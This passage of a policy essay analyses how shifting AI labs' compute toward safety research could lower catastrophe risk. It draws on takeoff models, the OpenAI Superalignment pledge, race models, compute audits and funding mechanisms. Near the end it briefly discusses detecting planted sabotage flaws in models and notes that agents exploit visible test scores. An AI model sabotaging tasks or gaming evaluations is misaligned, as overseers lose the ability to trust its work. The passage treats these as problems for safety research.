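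### Spending early

A lab can lower the risk of catastrophe much further by changing safety's share of compute over time than by keeping it constant. In the model, a constant share of nearly 15%, with the added compute taken from serving customers, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Giving safety about 26% for roughly the first 12 months and then returning to 5% takes the same amount of service from customers but lowers the probability to 52%. A plan with twelve steps, which starts with more than a third of compute in safety, lowers it to 51%. If the probability starts at 25% instead of 75%, a plan of this kind lowers it to 14%. None of these plans delays any capability.

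Moving compute to safety early works better in the model because knowledge gained sooner protects against more of the later risk. Customers also lose less early on, when the lab has fewer chips and weaker models. This early period takes up most of the calendar because research keeps accelerating, so the lab reaches the halfway point of the capability index only around month 15. The twelve-step plan keeps safety's share above its 5% minimum until that point. At full speed, three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months.

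The case for spending early is weaker if stronger models make safety research much more productive, as Amodei thinks they already have. Gan's baseline makes the pessimistic assumption that stronger models speed up capability research tenfold and safety research not at all. Gan finds that safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the takeoff period before the lab should stop favouring early spending, and even that might not be enough. Gan also assumes that the lab learns as much per month from a 5% share of compute at the start as it does later, when 5% is several times as many chips. If the lab learned more with more chips, starting early would have less of an advantage.

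None of these probabilities is an estimate of the real risk. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40%, which is also the group's judgement. Accepting both numbers means accepting that a year of ordinary safety work is very valuable, so it is unsurprising that more safety work also helps a lot. The model is more informative about who should bear the burden, because the 63.5% threshold is the same whether the starting probability is 75% or 25%.

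### How much the pace depends on compute

Gan assumed the square root, but a widely used formula gives almost the same answer for small cuts. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt considers how much faster research would go if AI sped up everything a lab's staff do. In Greenblatt's formula, progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

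Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this formula that researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of research if compute stayed the same. Tripling compute alone would make research about 1.6 times as fast.

With an exponent of 0.45, cutting capability research from 50% to 40% of compute slows it to 90% of its previous pace, compared with 89% under the square root. Gan's advice on where the compute should come from would change only if the exponent differed much more. Below 0.31, it should come from capability research however many chips customers could use, because the cut would cause so little delay. Above 0.85, it should come from customers even if they could never use the freed chips.

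Automation could push the exponent higher, because an AI agent's labour also runs on chips. Greenblatt's 0.45 applies when a lab loses experiment compute but keeps all its labour. If agents did all the work and a lab had to cut both its agents and its experiments by a fifth, the pace would also fall by a fifth, as if the exponent were 1. People still do some of the work, so the real figure is probably between 0.45 and 1. A cut to compute would then slow automated research more than human research, but it would also make customers wait longer.

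*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and predicts that if compute grows half as fast, that length will also grow half as fast. A single cut to the share of compute used for capability research has a much smaller effect. If compute doubles every six months, a lab that cut its capability research compute by a fifth would be back to its earlier amount in about two months. A limit meant to last for years would probably have to restrain compute growth as well as the share.

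### The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration

The best real-world evidence on labour and compute is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed and that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other labs. METR is still confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

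Besides training compute, a lab's researchers need chips for the many smaller experiments that test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that these chips account for much of the company's acceleration. If AI lets researchers produce twice as many ideas, a sensible lab will give them more chips for testing. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour alone speeds up research about 1.5 times, whereas doubling both labour and compute speeds it up twofold. Labour then accounts for 55% of the combined effect. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives about 44% for AI's own contribution, which Tadepalli puts at under half.

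Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives. If the company could get them only by taking them from customers or large training runs, it may have added fewer, and more of the acceleration would be due to AI. Anthropic's compute spending quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, but steady growth can't explain an acceleration. For extra chips to explain it, either total compute must have grown faster than before or experiments must have received a larger share. The published accounts don't report compute for experiments separately, so outsiders can't check.

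Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reads the same evidence differently. He thinks labour has accelerated but compute growth has not, so he takes the doubling to rule out the view that a shortage of compute makes extra labour nearly useless. He still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. Davidson and Tadepalli could both be partly right, because a lab can give its researchers more chips without buying chips any faster.

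In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats labour and experiment compute as about equally important, and estimates that researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to double overall progress. She thinks the required speedup may now be around ten times, because improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

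Randomised experiments could replace some of these guesses. METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models on one task, so it doesn't show how much faster researchers work with AI than without it. A similar experiment that also varied how many chips people could use would test both halves of Greenblatt's formula.

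For steering research with compute, the dispute matters mainly as evidence about the exponent. If Anthropic doubled its pace with hardly any extra chips for experiments, agents can partly make up for scarce compute, and capping the compute for capability research would slow it less than the formula predicts. If experiment compute was responsible for much of the speedup, such a cap looks more effective, as Tadepalli concludes. But each chip moved to safety research would then also slow capability research more. The same evidence could therefore strengthen the case for a cap, which is meant to gain time, and weaken the case for taking chips from capability research to use for safety.

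### How productive is safety research?

The most important number in the model is how much risk a month of safety research removes, and nobody has measured it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a government that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe near 1% and to delay no capability by more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final AI model in the scenario would carry about 57 times the permitted risk, so research has to halve the risk nearly six times. Gan assumes that a lab using all its compute for safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. The lab has at most 30 months to finish both safety and capability research. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the government cannot keep both promises, however the lab divides its compute.

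Gan does find a way to keep them at a fairly small loss to customers, if the assumed productivity is right. The lab spends its first seven and a half months entirely on safety research and then develops its models on the normal schedule. Customers lose about 4% of the value of five years of service, mostly early on. Growing compute limits the loss, since a lab that starts a year late can repeat its original capability research with an eighth of its chips instead of half.

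If a rule fixes compute shares, the government can predict roughly when new capabilities will arrive, but not how much risk will remain, because that depends on how well safety research works. If safety research is less than about 16% as productive as in the baseline, taking chips from capability research removes less risk than taking them from customers, because slowing capability research means the lab spends longer running models it has barely learned to make safe.

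Productivity has much less effect on which constant split is best. Gan tested 13 versions of how safety research might work, and in the ten where it doesn't advance capability, a regulator who had to choose a split in advance did almost as well as one who knew the best one. When safety research does advance capability, the error is larger, up to 5.9 percentage points if customers can use the freed chips. Capabilities then arrive sooner, so customers lose less service than the regulator expected, and the regulator could have given safety research more compute.

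The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because very capable AI that is still under control helps align its successors. If the danger continues, the best constant split at the 11.5% limit leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99% when customers can use the freed chips. That is a harsh case, but it shows how much of the improvement from 75% to 51% depends on the danger ending. Gan also models a single lab whose rivals don't respond to its actions, and assumes that the rules don't change how many chips the lab buys.

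Gan lists four things that someone would have to measure to test the model's predictions:

- how much compute goes to research;
- how many chips serve customers, and how many sit idle;
- how fast capability advances;
- how much particular pieces of safety work reduce the risk that assessors assign to a model.

Labs could measure the first three with better records. Measuring the reduction in risk is much harder, because a higher score on a deception benchmark doesn't show how much less likely a catastrophe has become. Assessors could be given two versions of a model, from before and after a safety team applied a new method, and estimate the risk of each without knowing which is which. They could then check their estimates against what happens with later models. But they couldn't check estimates of catastrophic risk this way, because there is no record of catastrophes to compare them with.

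A lab could test part of the model much sooner by doubling the compute for a random half of its safety projects. If Gan's learning formula holds for individual projects, those projects should progress about a fifth faster than the rest. A much bigger gain would mean that a shortage of compute is slowing safety research, while no gain would suggest that the research needs more people or better ideas.

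## Whether a promised share of compute can be checked and kept

Moving chips to safety research lowers risk only if they stay there. A lab's management can take them back as easily as it assigned them, and outsiders may not find out for months. The best-documented example is a promise OpenAI made in 2023.

### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI's July 2023 post *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to look for ways to control AI much smarter than people, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The company promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for this problem. It called the team its main research bet, but expected "many teams to contribute". The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on vast amounts of compute, so the project was an early attempt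 to steer automated research toward safety.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the chips OpenAI had secured by that July. If a lab's compute doubles every year, 20% of its starting stock is 1.25% of what it has four years later. The promise also didn't specify when the team would get the compute. A person familiar with the team's work said nobody had explained whether it meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

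About half a dozen such people told Kahn that the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. The team did publish experiments on whether a weaker model can control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. In April 2026 Tech Brew cited a *New Yorker* report that the team had received about 1–2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware.

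These accounts rely largely on anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. But when Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of Kahn's sources said the problem worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever lost his influence after Altman returned. One source said the team had been short of chips from the start. Either way, its share seems to have depended on a powerful advocate in the company.

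OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 that same month. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, the company said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm so they would not be isolated. That could improve their work, but it also made their share of the chips harder to track.

That summer, senators asked about the 20% in the U.S. Senate's *Letter to OpenAI*. OpenAI said it was keeping its promise, which it said covered safety work across the company. Altman repeated this in a post that NDTV reproduced. The 2023 announcement reserved the compute for superintelligence alignment, but not all of it for one team, so OpenAI was partly right. The announcement also described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Under the later wording, OpenAI can count both kinds of work toward the 20%.

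The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could technically still keep its promise. The senators asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI was not honouring the pledge, so the company could answer without giving one.

### Why labs take the chips back

At every budget review, a safety team has to compete for compute with customers and the next model, which matter more to investors who want growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster competitors, and that there is little evidence on how well voluntary measures work over time.

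Pressure from rivals affects individuals too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They took more risks when they were behind.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents an economic model of the same pressure among firms. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety as it races to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at a wide range of mental work. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. With enough firms, each expects to lose from achieving AGI but races anyway, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt it just as much.

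The model gives some support to promises by a single lab. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. OpenAI's pledge would not have been a convincing commitment, because its meaning was unclear and no outsider could check it.

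Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic. He extends his takeoff model to three competing labs, each of which wants to avoid catastrophe, finish early and win a commercial prize that is more likely to go to a lab that finishes ahead of the others. A lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers its industry's cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by at least

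*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*.

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much value a payoff loses by arriving a month later. *κ* measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, the threshold is about 0.083. Under a rule that bound all three labs, the threshold would be 0.0025, because the calculation would include the whole risk and a delay shared by everyone doesn't change who wins.

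The table compares what happens in this model when one lab cuts capability research with what happens when a rule makes all three cut it. Each lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, and the probability of catastrophe starts at 75%.

| Capability share after the cut | Rivals' share if one lab cuts | Catastrophe probability if one lab cuts | Catastrophe probability if all three cut |
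|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A lab acting alone achieves less than a third of the reduction that a common rule would. The strength of the race is an assumption, because Gan set *κ* to make the labs choose to put half their compute into capability research.

Rivals may not respond to a small cut. With *N* labs, they slow down only if the prize is worth more than *N* × (*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps by avoiding catastrophe, and they speed up if it is worth less. When one lab slows, the others become more likely to win, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. Extra speed also improves their odds by more than before, and this effect outweighs the first when the prize is small. The threshold is zero for two labs, three for three and eight for four, so a small act of restraint is more likely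 to spread when there are few competitors.

Labs can also offset part of the benefit of a safety promise by putting more compute into capability research. In Gan's model, when all three labs must give 25% of their compute to safety, they raise capability research from 50% to 75% and leave nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%. This probably exaggerates the problem, because the labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers during the race. Still, a promise about safety's share of compute is weaker if it doesn't cover capability research.

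In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal safety controls, a team to check those controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI or require them to publish the audit results.

### When restraint pays

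*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies whether two firms would hold back without any rule. In the model, each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, at a speed between 0 and 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety.

Let *λ* be the effective rate of disaster if both firms race, *α* the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. An outcome is stable if neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone.

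- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and permanent restraint is not.
- If *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and restraint are stable.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is stable and constant racing is not.

Suppose *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety advances at half the maximum speed, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a rate of 0.9, which is between the cutoffs, either outcome can last. In one such example, a firm that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing. If the rival is willing to match its restraint, both earn more than they would by racing.

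Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. If safety advanced at three quarters of the maximum speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a constant disaster rate of 0.9 would be high enough to rule out constant racing. But the firms in the model can't speed up safety by giving it more chips. And if safety is already too far behind, the leader keeps racing, because it would give up too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

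Secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its progress for a time *L* can build a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*). With safety advancing at half speed (*g* = 0.5), a year of secrecy gives it a lead worth six months of full-speed work. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if *L* is short enough for the threat of a renewed race to deter cheating. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, firms facing a high risk want to stop only if their rivals stop. When they can't observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give in.

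A single lab's restraint is therefore most likely to be worthwhile if the lab has few competitors, and if they can see what it is doing and would rather slow down than overtake it. Regular disclosures could help them see this, and would let a lab promise to hold back for as long as its rivals do.

### Work that is both safety and capability research

Counting chips is much easier than determining what they are used for. As Gan points out, cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one, but distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder. For example, OpenAI named reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a current alignment technique. That method also made chatbots far more useful and therefore easier to sell.

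A better score on a safety benchmark doesn't show whether safety research produced it. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues gave each model a capability score based on its results on general tests, then compared these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. On many of the benchmarks, more capable models did better. A lab could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

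Comparing the same model before and after a safety method is applied largely avoids this problem. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the trained models became worse at following precise instructions, so a general gain in capability is unlikely to explain their better behaviour. But this comparison can't show whether a lab will later use the method to build a more capable product.

Dean and Larsen count work that helps both safety and capability as capability research, which can greatly reduce a lab's reported safety share. Suppose 6% of a lab's research compute goes to work that helps only safety, 14% to work that helps both, and 80% to work that helps only capability. Under their rule, the lab reports 6%. If it could count the mixed work as safety research, it would report 20%, enough to meet a pledge like OpenAI's without reallocating any compute.

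Two labs' safety shares are comparable only if both labs use the same rule for counting work that advances both safety and capabilities. A lab could avoid much of the confusion by reporting this mixed work separately. Regulators could still count it toward a cap on capability research, and readers could see whether a lab with a low safety share was also doing a lot of work with some safety benefit.

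### From logs to an outside audit

Dean and Larsen describe how a company could account for all its compute in four steps. It would first log every job, recording its chip-hours, the type of chip, and who ran it. For research jobs, the log would also include the code and data. If an AI agent started the job, the log would identify the agent, so an auditor could trace a large group of experiments back to the project that launched them.

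The company would then classify the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. It would convert all chip-hours into a common unit, because an old chip does less computation in an hour than a new one. Otherwise, a safety team given the oldest hardware would appear to have more compute than it did. The company would also estimate how many chips sat idle and identify any customer use that it fed back into training.

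Next, it would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects it had classified as non-capability research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category belonged elsewhere, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If only 2% did, the chance would be about 45%. Readers would still have to recognise the mistake from the description.

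Finally, an outside auditor would check the account. Lifland says the auditor must confirm that the recorded work matches the published shares and that the records cover all the company's compute. He wants the checks to extend beyond large training runs. If a lab delayed only those runs, its researchers could keep improving their methods and then make a sudden leap when training resumed.

To discourage false reports, Dean and Larsen would first have companies include these accounts in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. Companies would later move the accounts to financial filings or another channel with real legal liability. Executives and directors who were liable for mistakes would have reason to check the figures themselves.

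Dean and Larsen conclude that the basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown when companies are under strong pressure to misreport. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's total compute, the audit could easily confirm a cut in capability research from 64% to 19%. It would be much less useful for checking a safety share of 4%, which is smaller than the possible error. Audits may therefore be able to enforce a cap on capability research well before they can enforce a small minimum for safety.

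### Publishing the research instead

The AI Futures Project proposes instead that labs be required to publish whatever they do with their safety compute. Auditors would then not have to classify each project, though they would still have to count the chips. Gan analyses an extreme version in which every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research raises the risk on the frontier they all share. In his model, the labs slow to the same pace they would choose under a common rule. That result depends on complete and immediate publication, because a lab that published late would have a head start. Foreign rivals could also use the findings.

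A rule that covered only the safety share would have a weaker effect, because labs could keep the rest of their research secret. It would still let other labs use the safety methods, which an audit would not. OpenAI promised in 2023 to share the results of its alignment work broadly, and the team's paper on supervising stronger models gave outsiders something to evaluate. But a paper doesn't show how much compute a team received.

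A publication rule would need an exception for safety research that could help attackers, such as work that finds dangerous capabilities or ways around a model's safeguards. An outside reviewer would have to approve each exception, or labs could use exceptions to keep ordinary research private. Because agents can produce papers faster than people can read them, a lab should also have to publish its code and failed experiments in a form that others can test, along with a short account of what it learned.

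### What a trial audit would have to show

A trial at two or more labs could test whether an error of 6% is realistic. Two teams of auditors would classify the same jobs without seeing the company's labels or each other's. If their estimates of the share of compute used for safety research differed by about one percentage point or less, an audit could check a promise to raise that share from 5% to 10%. If they differed by six points, an audit could check only promises of much larger changes.

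Both teams could miss the same thing, so the auditors would also have to check that the logs match evidence from outside the research department, such as chip purchases and electricity use. With the company's permission, a separate group would add deliberately misclassified jobs to the records to measure how many the auditors caught.

A year later, the auditors would check whether methods from projects classified as safety research had gone into training more capable models. If this happened often, the classification rule would be too loose, even if everyone had applied it correctly.

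The trial should also cover several budget reviews and, ideally, a competitor's release of a strong model. OpenAI's team lost out in quarterly budgets and in repeated decisions about extra chips. A one-week measurement like Anthropic's can show how much compute safety research has at the time, but not whether the lab would protect that share when it needed the chips for customers or its next model.

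## What funders and governments outside the labs can do

Foundations and governments can use their own money to steer research toward safety, and governments also buy AI services and make laws that labs have to obey. They can't reassign a lab's chips the way its managers can, who may give safety researchers thousands in a day and take them back at the next budget review. How far foundations and governments can steer research depends partly on how their budgets compare with what the labs already spend.

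### What one lab spends on safety compute

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute cost 58% of that quarter's revenue, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion, which implies a similar total of about $9.9 billion.

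These reports don't give the amount for safety research, but a rough estimate is possible. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers, by Gan's reading of the filing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, similarly reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion bill for those months went to serving customers. If the 73% still held in the third quarter, and 6% of it went to safety, as Anthropic measured for research compute in July, the company's safety compute for the quarter cost

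$9.9 billion × 0.73 × 0.06 = $0.43 billion.

The three numbers come from a quarter, a half-year and a single week. The 73% includes chips that serve free users, which pushes the estimate up, and the 6% leaves out work that advances both safety and capability, which pushes the estimate down. Epoch AI splits Anthropic's 2025 compute into $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving customers, and using that split would lower the estimate to about $0.36 billion. The estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude. Anthropic probably spends hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter on safety compute.

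Paying to change that share would be very expensive. On the same assumptions, raising safety's share of Anthropic's research compute from 6% to a third would take nearly $2 billion more each quarter, or about $8 billion a year. The US federal government, which spends roughly $150 billion a year on research and development, could afford that for one lab, but very few foundations could.

An outside funder could also rent chips elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding chips faster than the rest of the world, and OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025. By May, rental prices had risen by about 30%. If the two companies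 started with a fifth of the world's compute and their share kept growing by a third each year, they would have about 80% within five years.

The length of a grant affects how much compute it buys. Nolan reports that Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter mainly because it had bought compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. Researchers with one-year grants probably pay higher short-term prices too. A funder could get more compute for its money by reserving capacity for several years and sharing it among the people it supports.

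### What the outside programmes offer

The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), pays for alignment research with money from several governments, foundations and companies. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 grants, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The £27 million is roughly what Anthropic's safety compute costs in eight days, although the grants pay for people as well as compute.

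The programme drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. UK AISI invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, and the winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Many of the projects differ from the experiments that labs give their agents. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The system is meant to have as little ability as possible to pursue its own aims. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method that makes it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce.

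In February the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expected to open a second funding round that summer. It has since closed applications, and *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. This uncertainty could put off the people a safety funder most wants. A mathematician who spends two years learning about alignment needs some confidence that funding will be available in the third year.

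Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest private funders of AI safety. In early 2025 it asked for proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them within months.

Public computing programmes are larger but mostly don't steer research toward safety. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in 2025, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably had the equivalent of at least a million chips of similar power at the end of that year. By the shares used above, about 44,000 of those would have gone to safety, eight times as many as Isambard-AI has for all its users. In the United States, an official task force proposed in 2023 spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource. That would have been about $430 million a year for every kind of AI research,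 roughly what Anthropic's safety compute now costs per quarter.

| Programme | Money | Compute | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment Project** | £27 million, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million | Cloud computing and credits for using AI models | Alignment, including mathematics, economics and cognitive science |
| **Coefficient Giving's 2025 call** | About $40 million | Paid for out of the grants | 21 areas of technical safety research |
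| **Isambard-AI** | £225 million to build | 5,448 chips | AI and other sciences |
| **US National AI Research Resource pilot** | Mostly contributions in kind from agencies and companies | Time on public and company machines | AI research of all kinds, with safe and trustworthy AI an early priority |

A government that owns a supercomputer could reserve a fixed part of it for safety research without buying anything. It would have to turn away other scientists and, like the labs, would face arguments about what counts as safety research. But even a tenth of a machine like Isambard-AI would add substantially to the cloud credits that the Alignment Project planned to offer, which were worth up to £5 million according to DIGIT, a technology news site.

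Small grants also buy more research than they used to. The agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues cost about $4 an hour each, so a £1 million grant could keep nearly 40 of them running continuously for a year, not counting staff or the chips for training models. Outside funders can't match the labs' volume of research, but they can now pay for substantial work on problems the labs have neglected.

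### Choosing how to pay

A funder with a limited budget has to decide whether to pay for researchers' time or for their results. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for choosing. Clancy works at Coefficient Giving, and two of the other authors work at IFP.

In some past cases, the form of the funding seems to have mattered as much as the amount. NASA, for example, gave a single company a contract to carry supplies to the International Space Station, but later withdrew it. The agency then held an open competition and paid fixed sums whenever a company reached an agreed stage of development. This brought in new companies, including SpaceX.

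Clancy and colleagues suggest that a funder ask whether it can describe the problem, whether it can specify what would count as a solution, and whether it can tell in advance which teams are most capable. The table lists the types of funding they think make the best use of what the funder knows.

| Can describe the problem? | Can specify a solution? | Can identify the best teams? | Suggested funding |
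|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | No | Training people and building up a field; tax credits for research |
| No | – | Yes | Grants to researchers who choose their own topics; government research |
| Yes | No | No | A prize for whoever does best |
| Yes | No | Yes | Managed programmes like ARPA-E; joint ventures; research contracts |
| Yes | Yes | No | A prize for reaching a target; payments by stage; advance market commitments; a subsidy per unit sold |
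| Yes | Yes | Yes | Purchase contracts; grants for particular projects; loans |

An advance market commitment is a promise to subsidize purchases of a product that doesn't exist yet, provided it meets a set standard. Donors promised $1.5 billion this way for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries.

Paying for results gives researchers a stronger incentive, because they get nothing if they fail. It also lets a funder stay neutral about methods and teams. But it requires a precise target. If the target is vague, a funder could claim that the work fell short and refuse to pay, and researchers who expect this will put in less effort. Even a precise target can be wrong, in which case the funder pays for results it doesn't need.

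The method is a way of organising a decision, and nobody has yet tested whether funders who follow it get better research. It also doesn't help funders decide which problems deserve money, or how much.

### A problem with a measurable goal

Suppose a funder wants a tool that finds hidden flaws in AI models, such as a tendency to sabotage certain tasks. Researchers can plant such flaws in models, so the funder can require the tool to find at least 95 of every 100 planted flaws and raise a false alarm on no more than one clean model in 100.

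This might not be strict enough. If ten models in 1,000 had such a flaw, the tool would find nine or ten of them but also raise about ten false alarms, so roughly half of its warnings would be wrong. The funder would have to decide beforehand whether people could investigate every warning.

A funder may not know which team is most likely to succeed, especially now that a small group with good agents can try hundreds of methods. In that case, the funder could pay for results (see the table). A prize would need a secret test, because agents will exploit any score they can see. For the test, separate teams could plant new kinds of flaws in models released after the competition closes, which would also give some idea of whether the tools work on the next generation of models.

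Prizes suit outsiders better than labs. The $10 million from the Ansari XPRIZE, which rewarded the first reusable private spacecraft, would buy a little over two hours of Anthropic's compute at its third-quarter rate. The same sum could transform a university group, but the group may not be able to buy chips years before it gets paid. Clancy and colleagues recommend paying in stages in this situation. For example, a funder could pay a first instalment to any team whose tool finds half of the planted flaws.

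An advance market commitment would go further by paying for use. A government could promise $20,000 toward each of the first 5,000 audits done with a tool that meets the target, at a total cost of $100 million. But somebody has to order the audits. Governments of poor countries wanted the pneumococcal vaccine but couldn't afford it, whereas a lab that can afford an audit may not want one. The commitment would therefore work much better alongside a purchasing rule or a law that required audits.

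US agencies might find this awkward to set up because, unlike foundations, they generally can't hold money for longer than Congress allows when it grants the funds. They might need an outside body to hold the money.

### A problem without one

Funders will find it much harder to pay by results for research into whether a method of controlling AI will still work on systems far more capable than today's. Clancy and colleagues give AI safety as an example of a problem that a government can describe without knowing what a solution would look like or how to test for one.

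Going by the table, a managed programme, a joint venture or a research contract suits a funder that can identify good teams. These pay for honest attempts, whether or not they succeed, and let researchers change course. A programme director can also make sure the projects don't all depend on the same assumption. This matters more with automated research, since ten teams using the same model may not have ten independent chances of success. The director could require some teams to use a different model, or to have people do the thinking.

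If the funder can't identify good teams, the table suggests a prize for whoever does best. That advice seems weak here. The US defence research agency DARPA ran such a contest for driverless cars and gave $2 million to the team whose vehicle crossed a desert fastest. Ideas about controlling future AI can't be measured as objectively, and experts disagree about which alignment research is good, so a prize would mostly reward work that suits the judges' tastes. Training more people in the field would probably be a better use of the money, and the method allows for that.

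A government also has to decide where the research should happen. Foray, in *The public research system and the issue of directionality*, compares universities, whose scientists choose their own topics, with government laboratories, which work on what the state asks for. He warns that pushing scientists to change their plans has drawbacks in both, and recommends directing universities lightly and government laboratories more firmly. He would put most of the money into universities because they also educate students.

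There is a case for doing AI safety research in both universities and government institutes. Universities are well suited to open-ended questions, and they can train the additional people the field needs. But some of the work involves dangerous capabilities or secret details of a lab's models, which a government can handle more safely in its own institute. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and says it has priority access to the top models, and few universities have anything comparable.

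Foray thinks that centrally run missions make sense mainly in a crisis, when speed matters most and scientists can apply what they already know. By that standard, a mission would be much better suited to building tools to find planted flaws than to learning to control far more capable systems.

### Earlier and cheaper access to models

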